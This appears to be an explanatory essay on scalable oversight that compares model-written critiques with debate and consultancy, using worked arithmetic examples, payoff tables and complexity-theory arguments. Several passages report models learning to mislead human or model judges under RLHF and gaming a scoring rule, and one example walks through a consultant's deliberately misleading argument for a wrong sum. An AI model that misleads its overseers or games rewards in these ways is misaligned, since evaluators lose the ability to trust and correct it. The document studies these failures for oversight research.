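# Model-written critiques as special cases of debate and consultancy

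## What are a critique, a debate and a consultancy?

Critique, debate and consultancy are three procedures for judging answers from an AI model that knows more than its judge. In a critique, a model points out a specific flaw in an answer. In a debate, two models argue against each other in front of the judge. In a consultancy, a single model argues to the judge for one answer. The judge may be a person or a weaker model, and always makes the final decision. Researchers study these procedures as part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems accurately on tasks that people find hard to evaluate.

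OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives two everyday examples of such tasks: finding every bug in a codebase and finding every factual error in a long essay. A reviewer who misses a bug approves a bad program, but errors of judgement during training are a larger worry. Developers commonly improve language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs that score well. No step compares the outputs with known correct answers. When the judge accepts a wrong answer (a false acceptance), the model is rewarded for whatever made the answer convincing and learns to produce more of it. A false rejection, where the judge turns down a right answer, teaches the model to avoid answers that are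 right but look wrong. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) argues that if annotators cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains models merely to sound truthful.

It is harder to say how much this happens in practice, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tried to measure it. The researchers used RLHF to train a small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. Human evaluators then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. With one of the two reward models used, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers before training and 65.1% after, while the model's accuracy barely improved.

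Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind that experiment and found two serious faults. The training run cut the stories so short that roughly 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question, and the reward model was never given the story. They fixed both faults, switched to a newer model and reran one of the settings. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, with no sign of reward rising while accuracy fell. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they agree with the original paper that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. However, the 2024 results cannot establish how large the effect is in a competently run training process.

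The faults are still informative, because a reward model without the story is like a judge who knows less than the model and has to evaluate an argument without being able to check the facts. This limitation does not always lead to deception. When Chandna and colleagues restored the missing-text faults and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the misleading pattern did not return.

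Work with model judges gives some further support. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), which examines language models as sources of reward, reports that two papers of the same year, by Zhou and by Wang, found that models learn to exploit the false acceptances of a judge that has no reference answer. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a cruder failure in a small legal-reasoning experiment. The share of outputs in the required format fell by 79 percentage points and accuracy also fell, yet the diagnostic score meant to catch such failures settled near 0.99. This is weaker evidence about judges who read arguments, because the model only had to get past a scoring rule and did not have to persuade anyone.

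### The protocols and where they came from

The proposer is the model that gives the answer under review. The critic is the model that critiques that answer, and may be a copy of the proposer. A forced critic must object even when it judges the answer correct, while a free critic may agree.

| Protocol | Who speaks, in what order | For which side | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | The proposer answers, then the critic comments | A forced critic objects; a free critic objects or agrees | Whether the answer is acceptable |
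| Single-turn debate | Two models each give one argument, with no replies | Opposing answers | Which answer is right |
| Multi-turn debate | Two models argue, and each can reply at least once | Usually opposing answers | Which answer is right |
| Assigned consultancy | One model argues, and the judge may question it | The answer it receives, wrong half the time | Which answer is right |
| Open consultancy | One model argues, and the judge may question it | The answer it has chosen itself | Which answer is right |

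Debate is the oldest of the three. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) reached it in *AI safety via debate* by starting from critiques. An answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to spot, so one could train a system to point out flaws as well as give answers. But the person may be unable to judge the flaw either. A claimed flaw can have a flaw of its own, which someone must then point out, and so on. They thought this regress leads to debate, in which one agent makes arguments, another points out flaws in them, and they continue until the judge knows enough to decide.

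"AI safety via debate" proposes a game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum. The scheme rests on an empirical claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim is true, an agent should learn during training that honesty wins. The debates are used to train the model, which can afterwards answer questions without holding a debate each time.

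The judge's confidence is a poor guide to when a debate should end, as the holiday example in "AI safety via debate" shows. One agent recommends Alaska and the other recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge could have felt sure after any of these statements and been wrong. In the ideal version, the debate runs until one agent sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

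Irving and colleagues also wanted the agents to choose what they argue for, even if both pick the same answer, so that no agent is rewarded for defending an answer it knows is false. Most experimenters have not let the agents choose. In their first trial, Irving and colleagues assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie, and Michael and colleagues assigned their debaters opposing answers at random. Turn order also varies between experiments. In Michael and colleagues' debates, both sides wrote their opening statements without seeing the other's, then the judge and the two debaters spoke in rotation until the judge ended the debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, kept the judge silent and fixed the number of rounds in advance, normally at three.

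*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) started a separate line of work on critiques. The team, at OpenAI, fine-tuned language models on human-written critiques, mainly of short summaries, and showed the models' critiques to human evaluators. The same model served as proposer and critic, because the critic should then know about any mistake the proposer knows about. It was a forced critic, meaning that it wrote a critique even when the answer was perfect. The team separately trained it to predict whether an answer had a flaw and whether a critique was good.

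Saunders and colleagues showed evaluators up to eight critiques of a summary and let them judge it for themselves. In an appendix, they describe a simpler setup in which a model answers, a model writes a critique, and the judge accepts the answer if and only if the critique is not helpful. They call this a two-step debate, which is one reason to suspect that people who discuss critiques and people who discuss debates are often describing the same thing.

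Consultancy began as a baseline for debate. Michael and colleagues removed the second debater to find out what that debater contributes. Their experts were mostly people, many of them university debaters, who stood in for future AI systems and argued about a story that the judge could not read. The consultant got twice a debater's space for text and quotations, so that the judge read as much argument per round as in a debate. Half the time, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer.

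They meant consultancy as a worst-case stand-in for RLHF, where a single judge also faces a single expert of doubtful reliability. They say it is worse than RLHF in two ways. The consultant tries to mislead the judge whenever it argues for the wrong answer, and it argues for the wrong answer half the time, whereas a model in RLHF may be right more often.

Kenton and colleagues also studied open consultancy, which they credit to Roger (2024) and regard as closer to how oversight would work in training. Scores from the two kinds of consultancy have to be interpreted differently, because a judge who believes everything gets exactly half the answers right under assigned consultancy but is right as often as the consultant under open consultancy. Such a judge still cannot tell when the consultant is wrong.

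### One wrong sum under each protocol

An addition problem illustrates how a critique, a debate and a consultancy differ. Saunders and colleagues used it as an example of a synthetic task, where a program can check every answer and critique.

```
    505,579
  + 900,050
  ---------
  1,505,629   the proposer's answer
  1,405,629   the correct answer
```

Suppose that the judge can add single digits reliably but has no time to work through the whole sum, which has six columns and carries to keep track of. The critic writes that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. The judge can then look at just that column, where 5 + 9 makes 14, which leaves a 4 unless there is a carry from the fifth column. A judge who decides without checking for that carry will probably reject the answer, which is the right decision.

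If the protocol allows a reply, the proposer can attack the point the critique left open by claiming that the fifth column carries a 1, so the sixth column comes to 15 and the 5 is correct. This reply is a critique of a critique, the counterpart of a rebuttal in a debate. It is false, but it is short, specific and as confident as the true critique, and a judge who takes it on trust will accept a wrong sum. The critic answers that the fifth column contains 0 and 0, so even with a 1 from the fourth column its total is at most 1, which cannot carry. The judge can settle the dispute without knowing whether the fourth column carried, so the dispute ends there instead of continuing to the right-hand end. The judge has added at most three small numbers at each step.

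In a single-turn debate, one model argues for 1,405,629 because 5 + 9 leaves a 4. The other argues for 1,505,629 because a carry makes the sum 15. Neither model can respond to the other, so the judge has to notice that the arguments conflict in the fifth column and check it, unless the honest model anticipated the claim about the carry and rebutted it. In a multi-turn debate, the honest model can reply to that claim after it is made.

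A lone consultant defending a wrong sum has good reason to go through every column. It might write that 9 + 0 = 9; 7 + 5 = 12, so write 2 and carry 1; 5 + 0 + 1 = 6; 5 + 0 = 5; 0 + 0 = 0; and 5 + 9 + 1 = 15. Every step is correct except the last, which reuses the carry already added in the third column. If the judge asks where that carry comes from, the consultant can plausibly answer that it comes from 7 + 5. A careful judge catches this, but has to think of the question without help, because the only other participant, the consultant, gains nothing by raising it.

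In assigned consultancy, the same model could equally have been told to defend the wrong sum, 1,405,629, and its walk-through would have been worded almost identically. An open consultant defends the wrong sum only if it chose that answer itself, perhaps because it made that same carrying error.

Critiques can also do harm. Suppose the proposer in the example gives the correct answer, 1,405,629. A free critic could agree with the sum, but a forced critic has to object to something. It might claim the same phantom carry and write that the sixth digit should be 5. A judge with no reply to read may then reject the correct answer.

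Addition makes all of these protocols look good, because the error is in one digit and any dispute about it comes down to a step that the judge can check. Few questions worth asking a powerful model are this easy to check. But the example still shows how similar the protocols are. A critic that names the wrong digit does what a second debater does when answering the first. If the proposer can't reply, the judge hears only one model, arguing that the answer is wrong, which looks a lot like a consultancy. Researchers have studied debate since 2018 and consultancy since 2023, with both human and model judges. If a critique is a short debate or a one-sided consultancy, their findings should bear on how far a judge can trust model-written critiques, and the question is which of those findings do.

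## When is a critique exactly a debate or a consultancy, and when does it only resemble one?

A result about debate or consultancy is certain to hold for critiques only if, under both protocols, the judge reads the same material and training rewards each speaker for the same outcome. If only the reading material matches, a judge would treat any given transcript the same way, but the speakers may learn to write different transcripts.

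Let x be the question and a the answer under review. The judge reads x, a and any messages about them, and forms a confidence v, between 0 and 1, that a is acceptable. The judge accepts the answer if v is above one half. If the question offers two answers, a and b, v is the judge's confidence in a and 1 − v is its confidence in b. Each speaker has a payoff, the quantity that training would push it to increase. A critic that objects to the answer normally has a payoff of 1 − v, which rises as the judge loses confidence in the answer.

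| Protocol | Speakers and order | Side | Chance to reply | Judge's questions | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced critique | Critic, after seeing the answer | Always against the answer | None | None | Critic 1 − v |
| Free critique | Critic, after seeing the answer | Critic chooses | None | None | Critic v if it agrees, 1 − v if it objects |
| Two-step debate | Proposer, then critic | Proposer chooses, critic opposes | Critic only | None | Proposer v, critic 1 − v |
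| Assigned consultancy | Consultant alone | Assigned at random | No opponent | Often | Judge's confidence in the assigned answer |
| Open consultancy | Consultant alone | Consultant chooses | No opponent | Sometimes | Judge's confidence in the chosen answer |
| Single-turn debate | Two debaters at once | Usually assigned | None | None | v and 1 − v |
| Multi-turn debate | Two debaters, at once or in turn | Usually assigned | Both | Sometimes | v and 1 − v |

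The payoffs are the ones each protocol would use in training, but many experiments don't train models with them. Kenton and colleagues only prompted their models to argue for a side. Saunders and colleagues trained their critic to imitate human-written critiques, so training never rewarded it for persuading a judge.

Protocols also vary in whether the judge can ask questions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) describes one debate format in which the judge only reads and another in which the judge may ask for clarification after each round. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) leaves out questions because preliminary experiments with one model showed no significant effect on accuracy. This may therefore be one of the less important differences when the judge is a model.

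### A forced critique is a consultancy about a different question

A forced critique, in which the answer is already fixed and the critic must object to it, is exactly a one-turn consultancy for the claim "this answer is flawed". The consultancy replaces the original question x with a yes-or-no question, "Is answer a to x flawed?", and the critic is a consultant that always argues for yes. Under either description, the judge reads x, a and one message, and the speaker earns 1 − v.

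A forced critique differs from assigned consultancy in how often the speaker is wrong. An assigned consultant is wrong half the time, while a forced critic is wrong whenever the answer is sound, which could be 10% of the time or 90%. In both cases, the judge learns nothing from the speaker's side, because the speaker didn't choose it, and can learn only from the content of the argument.

A free critic chooses its stance, so the stance is itself evidence. That makes the critic an open consultant on the new question. In practice, the two kinds of critic differ very little. Saunders and colleagues prompted their model to say whether there were any critiques of the answer and, if so, to write one. For the critique task, they filled in the "Yes" themselves, and the model had to continue from there. If the model had supplied that word, it would have been a free critic. In Elasky and colleagues'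 experiments, the critic decides whether it agrees before anyone makes a speech, and they describe it as closer to a verifier than to an advocate.

Critiques also resemble consultancy less closely when the model's own ratings of them are displayed. Saunders and colleagues showed evaluators up to eight critiques, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each one was, and displayed those estimates. A consultant could also make eight points, but by giving a critique a low score, the model in effect warns the evaluator that the objection is weak. A consultant trained to persuade would have no incentive to do that.

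Results from consultancies in which the judge can ask questions apply directly to written critiques only where the questions made no difference. A judge who can ask where a carry in a calculation comes from, for example, may expose a bad argument that a judge who only reads a critique would accept.

### An answer and its critique can be a two-step debate

So far the answer has been fixed. Suppose instead that a model wrote it, and that training will reward this proposer with v and the critic with 1 − v. The judge reads exactly what a judge of the forced critique reads, but the protocol is now a two-step debate because both sides are rewarded and their payoffs always add up to 1.

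The same transcript can therefore come from a consultancy or from a debate. If a person wrote the answer and no training depends on the verdict, the critic is a lone consultant. If the proposer's reward depends on the verdict, the exchange is a debate, and the proposer can learn to write answers that survive critiques, either by avoiding mistakes or by hiding them better. A judge who sees only one transcript can't tell which produced it, and should be equally accurate in both cases. Findings about the judge therefore carry over between consultancy and debate for a fixed set of transcripts, but not for a training run.

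In a two-step debate, the proposer picks its answer and the critic has to oppose it. This resembles what Kenton and colleagues call open debate, where one debater defends the answer the model would have given anyway and the other defends the alternative. The resemblance is closest when there are only two possible answers, because an argument against one is then an argument for the other. On an open-ended question, a critic can show that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one, which is easier than defending an alternative as a debater must.

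Whether critiques exactly match debate or consultancy also depends on what the judge decides. In Saunders and colleagues' two-step debate, the judge's decision about the critique determines whether the answer is accepted, whereas evaluators in their main experiment used critiques only as advice. Saunders and colleagues treat that experiment as a first test of recursive reward modelling, a proposal to train assistants on tasks that people can evaluate and then use those assistants to help people evaluate harder ones.

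The two rules can give opposite verdicts, as one published sample shows. A model summarised why Mike Pompeo wanted a more limited view of human rights, and wrote "principals" instead of "principles". All five critiques of the summary are about that word, and a human labeller marked three of them as helpful. Under the two-step rule, the judge must reject the whole summary because of the spelling mistake, whereas a judge who uses the critiques as advice can correct the spelling and accept the rest. In the second case, the proposer and a critic rewarded for helpfulness both do well, so their rewards are no longer opposed.

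Letting the critic agree with the proposer removes the opposition between them more directly. In what Elasky and colleagues call "proposer-critic debate", the two debaters can both win or both lose. If the critic agrees with a correct answer and the judge accepts it, neither gains at the other's expense. Theoretical results that assume a zero-sum game therefore don't automatically cover this protocol, even though every critique that objects looks just like a step in a zero-sum debate.

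The numbering of steps also causes confusion. Some introductions to the field call Saunders and colleagues' study a "one-step" debate, counting how often each side speaks. Saunders and colleagues match critiques to "2-step debate", counting every message, including the answer. On their scale, ordinary RLHF, where a person evaluates the answer unaided, is level one, and each layer of critique adds a level, so a critique of a critique would make it a three-step debate. On either count, the study is not a single-turn debate, in which the two sides argue in parallel without responding to each other, so anyone who reads "one-step" as "single-turn" will compare critiques with the wrong experiments.

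### A single-turn debate is two consultancies side by side

Each model in a single-turn debate does what a one-turn consultant does, and the judge simply gets both arguments.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) uses baselines that separate the parts of this comparison. The models argued about short stories that the judge, also a language model, could read only through quotations. The experimenters used the same consultant in three ways. Single consultancy is assigned consultancy without the judge's questions. In ensembled consultancy, the judge scores each side without seeing the other, and the experimenters average the two scores. In double consultancy, the judge reads both sides together and gives one verdict. If J is the judge's confidence in answer a after reading the messages in brackets, the three differ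 as follows.

```
single consultancy       v = J(x, argument for a)   or   J(x, argument for b)
ensembled consultancy    v = ½ [ J(x, argument for a) + J(x, argument for b) ]
double consultancy       v = J(x, argument for a, argument for b)
```

Suppose that a is right and the judge is too agreeable. The judge's confidence in a is 0.8 after the argument for a, and its confidence in b is 0.7 after the argument for b, which leaves 0.3 for a. A single consultant persuades the judge whichever answer it argues for, so if it is equally likely to argue for either, the judge is right half the time. Averaging the judge's confidence in a across the two arguments gives (0.8 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.55, just enough for the judge to pick a. Arnesen and colleagues' judge had this problem before fine-tuning, siding with the consultant 72% of the time although the consultant was right only half the time.

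Averaging can correct for a judge who trusts everyone too much, but it doesn't let the judge compare the two arguments, whereas double consultancy does. With one speech per side, double consultancy gives the judge exactly the same material as a single-turn debate, and this is the condition under which a debate is two consultancies side by side.

Even then, the speakers may behave differently. Arnesen and colleagues trained their consultants to persuade a judge who would hear from nobody else. A model trained for single-turn debates would always face an opponent, so it could gain by rebutting an argument it expected that opponent to make. A lone consultant has much less reason to do this, since raising the other side's best point may only give the judge doubts. Letting the judge ask questions would also make the protocols differ. So would letting the speakers choose their sides, because two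 debaters might pick the same answer and have nothing to debate.

In Arnesen and colleagues' full debates, each debater could use its second speech to respond to the other's opening, whereas a consultant used its second speech to add to its own case. The difference in judge accuracy between debate and double consultancy therefore measures how much refutation helps. Double consultancy closed most of the accuracy gap between single consultancy and debate, so hearing both sides mattered more than hearing them respond to each other, at least with a small debating model and a judge who couldn't read the story.

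A critique resembles both a debate and a consultancy. The critic has read the answer and can attack its reasoning, which a double consultant can't do to its rival, but the proposer can't respond to the critic. How much this matters depends on what the proposer wrote. If the answer is a full proof, the judge sees an argument and a rebuttal. If it is just the number 1,505,629, the judge hears an argument only from the critic, as with a single consultant.

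### Does an argument's persuasiveness depend on what stands next to it?

Treating a debate as two consultancies assumes that each argument is as persuasive beside a rival argument as it is alone. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) makes this assumption in a model of how to get answers from an expert AI that might be trying to mislead its judge.

Let c_c be how convincing the expert's best argument for the correct answer is, and c_i how convincing its best argument for the incorrect answer is. In assigned consultancy, a coin flip decides which of the two arguments the judge reads. Roger proposes letting the expert choose a side and justify it, with the judge's confidence as its reward. After training, no one judges the arguments, and the expert's choice is taken as the answer. If c_c is greater than c_i, arguing for the correct answer earns the most reward, even for an expert disinclined to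 do so.

Some numbers show how large the difference can be. Let c_c and c_i be the probabilities that the judge accepts each argument. Assigned consultancy then has an accuracy of

```
½ c_c + ½ (1 − c_i)  =  ½ + ½ (c_c − c_i)
```

With c_c = 0.8 and c_i = 0.7, assigned consultancy gives the right answer 55% of the time. An open consultant that knows these numbers will always argue for the correct answer, because the judge is more likely to accept a correct argument (0.8) than an incorrect one (0.7), so its choice is right 100% of the time. The judge is no better than before. The gain comes from letting the expert act on a small difference that a judge who reads only one of the arguments can barely use. Roger notes that assigned consultancy could also reach 100%, but only with a judge who knows exactly how convincing a correct argument should be.

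Roger also argues that open consultancy can beat debate. In his model, the convincingness of the correct argument varies around an average of ε and that of the incorrect argument around −ε, both with a standard deviation σ much larger than ε. The argument that turns out more convincing wins the debate, so if ε is a tenth of σ, the correct side wins only about 56% of the time. An open consultant can't predict this variation, so it always picks the side with the higher average, which is the correct one.

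In a second example, the judge can read only Spanish, but most of the decisive quotations are in other languages, so debate is little better than a coin toss. But if the expert doesn't know about this weakness, it should still argue for the right answer every time, in case the judge can check the quotation.

A free critic is an open consultant on whether an answer is flawed. If it is trained to be as convincing as possible, it should object when it expects an objection to be more persuasive than a defence, and agree otherwise. If true claims are easier to argue for, the judge should learn a good deal from the critic's stance alone. A forced critic doesn't choose its stance, so the judge can't learn from it which side the critic expected to be more persuasive.

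The comparison with debate is somewhat unfair because the debaters in Roger's examples have to argue for opposite answers, while the consultant can choose which answer to argue for. A researcher who had worked on debate experiments pointed out in a reply that training by debate would also teach a model to choose the answer it expects to win with. Open consultancy should therefore be compared with open debate. Roger accepted that debate used as a training signal would have the same benefits.

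Akbir Khan, who worked on *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made the more basic objection that an argument has no fixed convincingness that carries over from consultancy to debate. For example, he said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and that a non-expert judge might accept either one when reading it alone. In a debate the judge can choose only one, so the judge's confidences in the two sides must add up to 1, whereas in two separate consultancies they could both be 0.9.

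Seeing two opposing arguments side by side can help a judge even when neither contains a reply to the other. Suppose the false argument is that the square root of 3 is 1.7320508, which is 17,320,508 divided by 10,000,000 and hence a ratio of whole numbers. A judge who saw only this argument might well accept it. The true argument is that no ratio of whole numbers gives exactly 3 when squared, so a judge who sees both knows to square 1.7320508. The result is about 2.99999997. The false argument is now much less convincing, because the judge can see that it used an approximation in place of the square root itself.

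Khan also saw no reason to expect c_c to be greater than c_i when the judge hears only one side. If false arguments are more convincing, letting the consultant choose its answer does harm. With c_c = 0.6 and c_i = 0.8, assigned consultancy is right 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. An open consultant trained to persuade would choose the false answer every time, whereas a coin flip makes even a dishonest consultant argue for the truth on half the questions.

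Roger replied that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate for very capable AIs, largely because interactions between arguments often matter. He thought it an open empirical question when and for which tasks this begins, and allowed that he might have overstated the case against assigned consultancy. What remains between them is how much of a debate's value comes from those interactions. One can write the judge's final view, measured in log-odds, as a sum:

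```
view after both arguments  =  starting view
                              + effect of the argument for a, read alone
                              + effect of the argument for b, read alone
                              + effect of seeing them together
```

Roger's noise model sets the last term to zero, which is the only case where a debate can be predicted from two separate consultancies. Khan thinks the last term matters most, and in the square-root example he is surely right. The term should be large where two arguments contradict each other at a point the judge can check, and small where they rely on different evidence the judge must take on trust. A critique also benefits from this term if the answer contains enough reasoning to compare it with. An experiment in which a lone consultant misleads the judge may therefore understate how useful a critique of a worked solution is, but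 it is a much better guide to a critique of an answer given without reasoning.

### The share of flawed answers changes the result

A forced critique and an assigned consultancy also differ in how often the speaker is wrong, and this can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a judge accepts an objection to 80% of flawed answers and to 40% of sound ones. The formula for assigned consultancy, with c_c = 0.8 and c_i = 0.4, gives an accuracy of 70%, but it applies only when half the answers are flawed.

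| Out of 100 answers | 50 flawed | 30 flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers rejected | 40 | 24 |
| Flawed answers accepted (false acceptances) | 10 | 6 |
| Sound answers accepted | 30 | 42 |
| Sound answers rejected (false rejections) | 20 | 28 |
| Right decisions | 70 | 66 |
| Right decisions if the judge accepts everything | 50 | 70 |

When 30% of the answers are flawed, the judge with a critic is right 66% of the time, while a judge who accepts every answer without reading a critique is right 70% of the time. More generally, if a share q of the answers is flawed, the judge with a critic is right on a share 0.8q + 0.6(1 − q), and the judge who accepts everything is right on 1 − q. The two are equal when q is one third. Below that, the critic lowers accuracy, so a critic that used to help can start to do harm just because the proposer has improved.

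Proposers in real experiments are often near this point. In Elasky and colleagues' five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, the stronger model solved 60.5% to 73.7% of the problems when asked directly, so roughly 26% to 40% of its answers would be wrong.

A judge who knew that most answers were sound could demand more from each objection, which would change the two acceptance rates. The calculation holds them fixed, as one implicitly does when applying a result from a balanced experiment to an unbalanced task. Applying a consultancy result to critiques in this way requires both rates, not just a single accuracy figure. For example, three judges could each score 70% on a balanced set if the first rejected 80% of flawed answers and accepted 60% of sound ones, the second rejected 60% and accepted 80%, and the third had 70% for both. When 30% of the answers are flawed, they would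 score 66%, 74% and 70%, respectively.

Accuracy also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. In the example, the critic reduces false acceptances from 30 to 6 but adds 28 false rejections. The critic is still worth having if a false acceptance is more than about 1.17 times as bad as a false rejection. Elasky and colleagues think false acceptances are worse in training, because they teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false rejections only withhold a reward. This somewhat understates the harm of false rejections, which also steer a model away from right answers that look wrong, but it is a good reason not to choose a protocol by accuracy alone.

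Elasky and colleagues score the judge's verdicts by macro-F1 instead of accuracy, because the share of correct answers varies between their settings and a judge who defaults to one verdict could score well on accuracy. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for flawed answers and one for sound ones. Each F1 score falls when the judge misses answers in that class or wrongly assigns answers to it. With 30% of answers flawed, the judge with the critic gets a macro-F1 of about 0.65 and the judge who accepts everything gets 0.41, which reverses their ranking by accuracy. Both rankings are valid because macro-F1 reflects how well the judge tells flawed answers from sound ones, while accuracy reflects how often the judge is right on the given mix of answers.

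Showing several forced critiques makes false rejections more likely if the judge must reject an answer as soon as one critique seems valid. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 40% of objections to sound answers. If each answer faced eight independent objections, only 1.7% of sound answers would survive. Real critiques overlap, as the five complaints about one misspelt word did, so they would increase false rejections by less.

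A free critic can reduce the damage. Suppose it agrees with half of the sound answers and a tenth of the flawed ones, the judge accepts every answer the critic agrees with, and the critic's remaining objections persuade the judge at the same rates as before. If 30% of answers are flawed, false rejections per 100 answers fall from 28 to 14, while false acceptances rise from 6 to about 8. Accuracy reaches 78%, compared with 70% for accepting everything. All of the improvement comes from the critic's ability to tell flawed answers from sound ones and its willingness to act on it. If the critic agreed with every answer, the judge would accept everything.

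## How much can a judge verify with one critique, or with a critique of a critique?

The judge in those calculations believes many false objections, as real judges do. We can find the most that critiques could achieve by assuming instead that the judge never makes a mistake about anything it has time to check, and that the models always write the most effective message. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, covers this case precisely. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, trace the idea of all-powerful advisers convincing an efficient judge back to work from 1981. Irving and colleagues applied it to AI by replacing the human judge with an efficient algorithm and giving the debaters unlimited computing power. They call the results "analogies only" because they don't expect anyone to train models that powerful.

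### What a judge can check without a critic

An algorithm is efficient, or polynomial-time, if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. When n is 60, an algorithm that needs n³ steps takes 216,000 steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in a fraction of a millisecond. An algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps would take the same computer about 36 years. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that an efficient algorithm can answer on its own.

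NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that an efficient algorithm can check. Suppose a delivery firm asks whether one van can visit all 20 of its depots in a day. There are about 2.4 quintillion orders in which to visit them, but if someone proposes a route, the judge only has to add up the driving times. The class co-NP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof. "Is it impossible for one van to visit every depot in a day?" is in co-NP, because a single good route proves that the answer is no.

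No one knows a general way to write a short proof that no good route exists. Most computer scientists believe that NP and co-NP differ and that both are larger than P, but no one has proved it. Every claim below that one protocol is more powerful than another depends on beliefs of this kind.

### Each turn adds a quantifier

Now suppose the firm's region floods, and the firm can afford to raise some of the roads above the water. It asks whether any plan within its budget would let the van finish its round in every flood. A proposer offers a plan that lists the roads to raise and tells the driver how to detour around the others. If the plan leaves 60 roads exposed and any 15 of them may flood, there are about 53 trillion possible floods. The judge can check any one flood by following the driver's instructions, but checking them all at one per second would take 1.7 million years. A critic only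 has to name one flood in which the van is late, and the judge can check that one.

If the plan has no instructions for the driver, one critique is no longer enough. The critic writes that no route works when 15 particular roads flood, and the judge can't confirm this without ruling out every route. If the critic is wrong, the proposer can critique the critique by giving a route that does work in that flood, and the judge can check that route by adding up the times.

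Let x be the question, a the answer, c a critique of a, and r a critique of c. The judge's checking procedure, V, outputs 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". With one critique, V(x, a, c) is 1 unless c identifies a valid flaw in a. When the judge also sees r, V(x, a, c, r) is 1 unless c identifies a valid flaw and r fails to rebut it. The proposer picks the answer and needs only one that works, so the quantifier for a is ∃a ("there exists an a"). That answer has to withstand any critique the critic might pick, so the quantifier for c is ∀c ("for every c").

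| What the judge reads | The proposer chooses the answer | The answer is already fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | V(x): P | – |
| An answer | ∃a V(x, a): NP | V(x, a): P |
| An answer and a critique | ∃a ∀c V(x, a, c): Σ₂ | ∀c V(x, a, c): co-NP |
| An answer, a critique and a critique of the critique | ∃a ∀c ∃r V(x, a, c, r): Σ₃ | ∀c ∃r V(x, a, c, r): Π₂ |

These classes are the lower levels of the polynomial hierarchy. The number in each name is the number of quantifiers. Σ means the formula starts with "there exists", and Π means it starts with "for every". P is level 0, and NP and co-NP make up level 1.

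Fixing the answer in advance removes the first quantifier, so every entry in the right-hand column is one level lower than its neighbour. The question is now whether a particular answer a is acceptable, rather than whether x has an acceptable answer. This agrees with the earlier finding that a forced critic of a fixed answer is a lone consultant for the claim "this answer is flawed". The judge can decide questions in NP with one adviser arguing for "yes", and questions in co-NP with one adviser arguing against a fixed answer. A critique therefore gets the judge to the second level only if the proposer is also a player that chooses its answer to survive the critic.

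### What a long debate adds

Any fixed number of turns corresponds to a fixed level of the hierarchy. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Any question that debate can settle is in PSPACE, because a computer can work out who wins under best play by going through all the possible debates one at a time. There are exponentially many, but the computer can reuse the same memory for each one. The converse follows from a textbook theorem that every question in PSPACE can be written as a chain of alternating quantifiers with an efficient check at the end. Irving and colleagues read that chain as a debate in which one debater fills in the messages after each ∃, the other fills in those after each ∀, and the judge performs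 the final check. Every question in PSPACE therefore has an efficient judge for whom optimal play gives the right answer.

They illustrate this by counting prime numbers. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose the proposer says there are 169. No single number shows that this total is wrong, so the critic asks for the count in each half. The true counts are 95 below 500 and 73 from 500 upwards, so the proposer has to exaggerate one of them, perhaps by claiming 74 in the upper half. The critic disputes that half, the proposer splits it again, and after ten splits they are arguing about one number. If the proposer claims that 961 is prime, the judge can reject this because 961 is 31 × 31. The judge has only had to check that each pair of counts adds up to the total claimed and test whether one number is prime. With an upper limit of 2⁶⁰, sixty splits would replace more than a quintillion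 such tests.

If the exchange stopped after the first critique, the judge would know only that the critic disputes the upper half, and would have to test 500 numbers to find out who is right.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) imagine a reviewer who claims that a function in a large code change returns a wrong value. The coder traces the function to show that the value is right. The reviewer then disputes what one library function does, the coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge can quickly look up the version number. With only the first critique, the judge would have had to trace the function and discover the library problem unaided.

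### What one critique can do on its own

A judge who reads one critique of a fully worked answer may need to read very little else. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. They describe a two-step debate using a technique they call cross-examination, in which one debater writes out an entire computation and the other critiques it by pointing to a single step that doesn't follow. If the computation is a circuit of s simple operations, each with two inputs, the judge reads the location of the disputed step, its claimed result and its two inputs. This takes log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million operations.

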